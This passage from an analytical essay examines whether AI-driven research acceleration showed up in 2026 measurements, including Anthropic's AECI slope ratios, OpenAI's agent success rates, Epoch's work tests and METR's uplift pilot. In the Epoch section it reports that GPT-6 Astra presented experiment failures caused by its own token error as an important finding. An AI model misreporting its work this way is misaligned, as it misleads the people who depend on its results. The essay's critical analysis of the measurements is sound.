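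The second ratio is so high because Mythos Preview is the only model after the breakpoint, and Anthropic announced it just 61 days after Opus 4.6. When one model follows the breakpoint and the two lines meet there, the ratio is:

1 + d/(b × T)

Here d is how far the new model lies above the old trend, b is the old rate, and T is the time since the breakpoint in years. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days later, it put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old trend of 13.6 points a year. This gives a ratio of 1 + 5.8/(13.6 × 0.167), or about 3.6. A score three points lower would make the ratio 2.2, and a score three points higher would make it 4.9. If Anthropic had announced a model with the same score two months later, the ratio would have been only 1.8, so a company's launch schedule can change the result as much as the model's ability can.

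Anthropic calculates its 95% intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These intervals are probably too narrow. If the benchmarks were independent and equally informative, leaving out a fifth of them would produce only half the variation expected from choosing an entirely new set. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, particularly because most of them are too easy for Mythos Preview.

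The company also refitted the index using only the data available at each past release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. It concluded that progress had accelerated, but that the size of the acceleration varied considerably with the data and method.

### What caused the rise

A slope ratio measures a change of pace but not its cause. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, after the people involved said they had received no significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but other readers cannot check it, because Anthropic gave the details only to external reviewers to avoid revealing sensitive research. Interviews about particular advances may also miss small AI contributions spread over many experiments, such as faster coding.

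Anthropic also pointed out that the AECI is a backward-looking measure. Mythos Preview's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI contribution would have come mostly from earlier models. That is a good reason not to treat the bend as evidence of what Mythos Preview itself can do, but earlier models may still have contributed to it. Because of this lag, the AECI would reveal a self-accelerating process only after one model had already helped to build the next.

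Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40 times normal productivity.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. The two estimates are easier to compare if we assume that progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power:

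| | Power | Progress at 4× productivity | Productivity needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.3× | 40× |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 1.75× | 5.6× |

A modest further gain in productivity would cross Anthropic's threshold by Greenblatt's estimate, but the threshold is still far away by Anthropic's. Neither the slope ratio nor the survey can settle this disagreement. The survey was an informal, voluntary poll with 130 responses. People may also be four times as fast at the tasks they now choose to do with AI without being four times as fast at their whole job.

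Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, and in some cases the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it looked only at positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

Together, these arguments make it unlikely that AI alone doubled the pace before April 2026. They are weaker evidence that AI contributed little, because most of them rely on the judgement of people at Anthropic, whose policy is at stake. Anthropic was also less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

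Model size is another possible cause. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its greater size. If he is right, moving to a larger class of model would raise the scores once, and progress could then continue at the old rate.

### The releases that do not count

The next test was Opus 4.7, which Anthropic placed about 1.0 point above a straight line through the company's eight earlier records, ending with Opus 4.6. At the old rate of progress, that is less than a month ahead of that line, compared with about five months for Mythos Preview.

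Opus 4.7 did not change the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and so set no record. Adding it to the calculation above would reduce the ratio from 3.6 to about 2.3. Its lower score is reasonable evidence that Anthropic could not yet produce the same gain in an Opus model. It is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because staff had been using an early version widely for only seven weeks.

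Leaving some models out makes sense, because a small, cheap model's low score doesn't mean that the company's research has slowed down. But under Anthropic's rule, an unusually high score also keeps its full influence until a later model beats it. A year without a new record would leave the ratio unchanged, even though it would be strong evidence of a slowdown. A publisher could avoid this by recording the best available score every month, even when it hasn't changed, and by tracking each size of model separately.

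The ratio also excludes several later models. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 155.5 in May 2026, against 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. This comparison used 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, likewise says that the model does not advance the company's frontier.

### Whether the bend lasted

The next record came on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.29. Anthropic had refitted the whole index, and the highest score for any version of Mythos Preview was now 158.91. The gain was 2.4 points in 63 days, or about 14 points a year. The table compares this gain with those the earlier rates would have produced.

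| Rate after Mythos Preview | Expected gain in 63 days |
|---|---|
| 13.6 points a year (old trend) | 2.3 points |
| 28.8 points a year (ratio of 1.86) | 5.0 points |
| 67.4 points a year (ratio of 4.3) | 11.6 points |

Mythos 5 was above the old trend line by about the same amount as Mythos Preview, so the measured gain between the two models almost exactly matches the old trend. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress then continued at its earlier rate.

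That interpretation is plausible, but two scores cannot confirm it. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about ±5.2 points, which rules out a rate of 67.4 points a year but not one of 28.8. With intervals this wide, comparing two scores would not have an 80% chance of distinguishing a doubled pace from the old one until about six months after Mythos Preview.

A two-piece line that cannot jump would also be slow to show a return to the old rate. If Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are both 5.8 points above the old trend, fitting a line with a bend at Opus 4.6 gives a slope ratio of about 2.5, while allowing a jump there gives a ratio of about 1. Anthropic should therefore report both fits, because a bend would suggest that progress is still faster than the old rate and a jump would not.

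METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also found an advance roughly in line with the trend. This evidence is useful but limited, because METR could not set an upper limit on the model's ability with those tasks and relied partly on information from Anthropic.

In another of Anthropic's tests, a measurement problem could easily have looked like acceleration. The test requires a model to make a small language model train as fast as possible, and Anthropic had run it on several types of processor. When Anthropic reran it on a single type, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times, while Mythos 5 achieved 70 times. Comparing Mythos 5's new result with Mythos Preview's old one would have suggested an improvement of 64% instead of 14%.

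The July results complicate the explanation based on size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research ability, and Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the AECI also points to similar performance. If Opus 5 scored about 161, it was roughly four points above the old trend, while Opus 4.7 was only one point above it in April. Anthropic may have found other improvements, or it may have used the larger model to help train the smaller one. Either way, a rule that counts only record scores would probably miss this rise among Opus models, just as it missed Opus 4.7's low score.

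By September, Anthropic still saw no dramatic acceleration. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model's ability to speed up the company's AI research as in line with current trends. METR's findings were again consistent with this.

Mythos Preview's higher level therefore lasted, but there is no good evidence that its steeper slope did. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 raised the question of acceleration again in November. On Epoch's public index, Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the projected trend, almost the same lead that Mythos Preview had on Anthropic's index in April. This could be another single jump, and only later records can show whether the pace between jumps has changed. But repeated jumps would also speed up progress overall. Adding 5.8 points every seven months to a steady 13.6 points a year would raise the average rate to more than 23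 points a year.

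## Repeated measurement of real work, and how it compares with the indices

Both the ECI and METR's time horizon are based on tasks that people wrote or collected for testing. In 2026, OpenAI, Epoch AI and METR measured how well AI systems do the kind of work their own staff need done. Their results show clear improvement, but from a much lower level than the benchmark scores suggest.

### Research tasks delegated at OpenAI

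OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the company's coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. OpenAI estimated how often they finish research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two groups of tasks, sorted by how long a person would need:

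| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI described its method in a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If it kept these rules in November, the rise from 23% to 46% is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 50 sessions at each date, the rise would be 2.5 standard errors.

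Leaving out uncertain outcomes could matter more. If 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 35 are unclear, the published rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. If the classifier labeled fewer tasks unclear in October than in March, the published rate could change even if the agents had not improved.

The mix of tasks changed too. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, researchers were using them much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, and were giving them longer tasks. Suppose that a fifth of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are code for running models. At the October rates for those two types, the overall success rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to two fifths of the tasks, it would rise to 47% with no improvement at either type of work. OpenAI could remove this effect by weighting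 the types of work equally at every date. Changes in the tasks can also make progress look smaller than it is, because researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder tasks of the same length.

Researchers were also spending more on agents. By mid-August, a tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and in November *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported daily bills of up to $23,000. Some of that money paid for running more agents at once, but if agents also used more computing power on each task, part of the higher success rate came from the larger budget.

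Counting only unaided successes understates how useful the agents are. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If exactly half of the successes needed help, an unaided rate of 13% would mean that 26% of tasks succeeded with or without help. This helps explain why OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That description covers well-defined tasks under human direction, whereas the success series covers whatever researchers chose to delegate.

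### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI began in February with a small test, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his job, and they failed all three. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface of an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of another article to a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

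The last of these jobs takes Ho about two hours. The longest 50% horizon METR had measured at the time was about five hours, but that was mostly for software work. This job required an agent to operate ordinary websites. Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of doing each task well enough by the end of 2026, so later tests can show whether progress was faster than he expected.

Epoch AI later expanded the test to five categories of work, including graphic design and research planning. It judges the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these standards, the highest score on the work tasks. The two models also led the ECI, with scores of 164 and 166 respectively (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

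Even at a score of 65%, a person still had to find and fix the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check for whether the experiment had run and produced a report could have missed this error.

In November, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met Epoch's employee standard, although the first two lead the ECI. This is good evidence that a high index score does not mean a model can take over a job, at least at Epoch. But it is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because a model that goes from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 95% still fails.

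A pass-or-fail standard can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. Its pass rate rises to 35% if the chance is 90%, and to 90% if the chance is 99%. A publisher that wants to follow progress should therefore report both the share of requirements met and the share of tasks passed.

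Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts. Dropping a solved task keeps the test difficult, but it hides the improvement. If five tasks average 60% and a sixth reaches 100%, dropping the sixth lowers the overall average from 67% to 60%. Counting the tasks that AI has taken over would preserve a record of the improvement.

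The Remote Labor Index tests systems on 240 freelance projects, from architecture to video, and people compare the results with the work of paid professionals. At its release, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best result therefore rose from 6 projects to 38. Better software around the models, which the center improved for the later tests, may account for some of the increase. Even so, the index shows that the success rate on paid work can rise quickly while systems still fail at most projects.

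### The same task with two models

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR piloted a design that keeps the task the same. It randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

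METR's earlier trials compared working with AI to working without it. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping more than before, but its newer data were weak evidence of how much (METR, 2026). It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Random assignment on a fixed task keeps a change in the mix of tasks from looking like an improvement in the model.

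However, this result compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people worked than they would have without AI. It also covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure. The size of the speed-up also depends on how quickly the returns to further work diminish. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time to 30 minutes after four hours of work, and to 28 minutes after eight. A model that helped people reach 28 minutes after four hours would count as a twofold speed-up, although the script would run only two minutes faster than it did after four hours with Opus 4.6.

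Anthropic released the two models about four months apart. On METR's latest trend, the time horizon roughly doubles in that time, which is close to the 1.8-fold speed-up. But the horizon describes tasks that a system does alone, while the pilot measured hours of human work. More pilots with other tasks and models would show whether the two measures usually move together.

### Whether benchmark horizons are thirty times too long

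Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At 80% success, METR time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores were 33 times the horizon he derived from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one he derived from Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing.

Those ratios compare the same models on both sides. Naam gives larger ratios, of 133 and 177, for the best model available on 1 September, whose 80% horizon he puts at 26.7 hours. They imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, but they are less fair because they compare a newer model with the ones in the companies' data. The 26.7-hour figure is also extrapolated from ECI scores and is well beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

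Even the smaller ratios compare different kinds of measurement:

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal series |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained, with clear instructions | Work that researchers chose to delegate |
| Success | Mostly an automatic check of the result | An AI classifier's judgement, with no human intervention |
| Human time | Mostly measured, with people new to the task | Estimated |

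METR warns that its horizons do not carry over directly to ordinary jobs. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check. The human times also differ. If the newcomers METR timed take three times as long as OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI bases its estimates on its researchers, this alone accounts for a threefold difference.

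The two measures may also differ in what they count as a long task. METR requires a long task to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. Watching a training run for four hours may be closer to repeating a short check many times than to doing one four-hour task.

Using 80% success makes the comparison especially sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If 15% of real tasks fail however short they are, because the request is faulty or the computers break down, the system must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls to 7.5 minutes. Together with the factor of three for human times, this fourfold drop would explain a twelvefold difference, leaving a factor of less than three for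 messier work and stricter judging.

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a ratio of 33 could arise even if METR's measurements are correct. Naam is right that a horizon of several hours on METR's tasks is no reason to expect the same at work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

As with errors in METR's human times, a difference in the length of two horizons does not imply a difference in their growth rates. If horizons of 300 and 3 minutes both double every six months, they will be 1,200 and 12 minutes after a year, and the first will still be 100 times the second. According to Epoch AI, METR found that horizons on tasks that require a system to operate a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than in its main results but grew at about the same rate. If OpenAI's internal horizon also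 stayed 33 times shorter, it would be about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace.

Naam's stronger claim is that the OpenAI horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predict. The March and October rates above allow a rough check. The first two rows of this table come from treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale) and fitting METR's curve through them. The last two rows show the result if the March rate for the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%.

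| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, with 15% in March | 35 minutes | 133 minutes | 3.6 months |
| 80% horizon, with 15% in March | 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 4.5 months |

The first two rows seem to support Naam, and the 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes his ratios imply. But changing one success rate by two percentage points, which is one standard error for a sample of about 280 sessions, brings the 50% doubling time into line with METR's and cuts the 80% doubling time by three quarters. The 80% horizons are particularly uncertain because they extrapolate the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Naam's comparison from June to October covers an even shorter period, so the same error in a success rate would distort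 the growth rate more.
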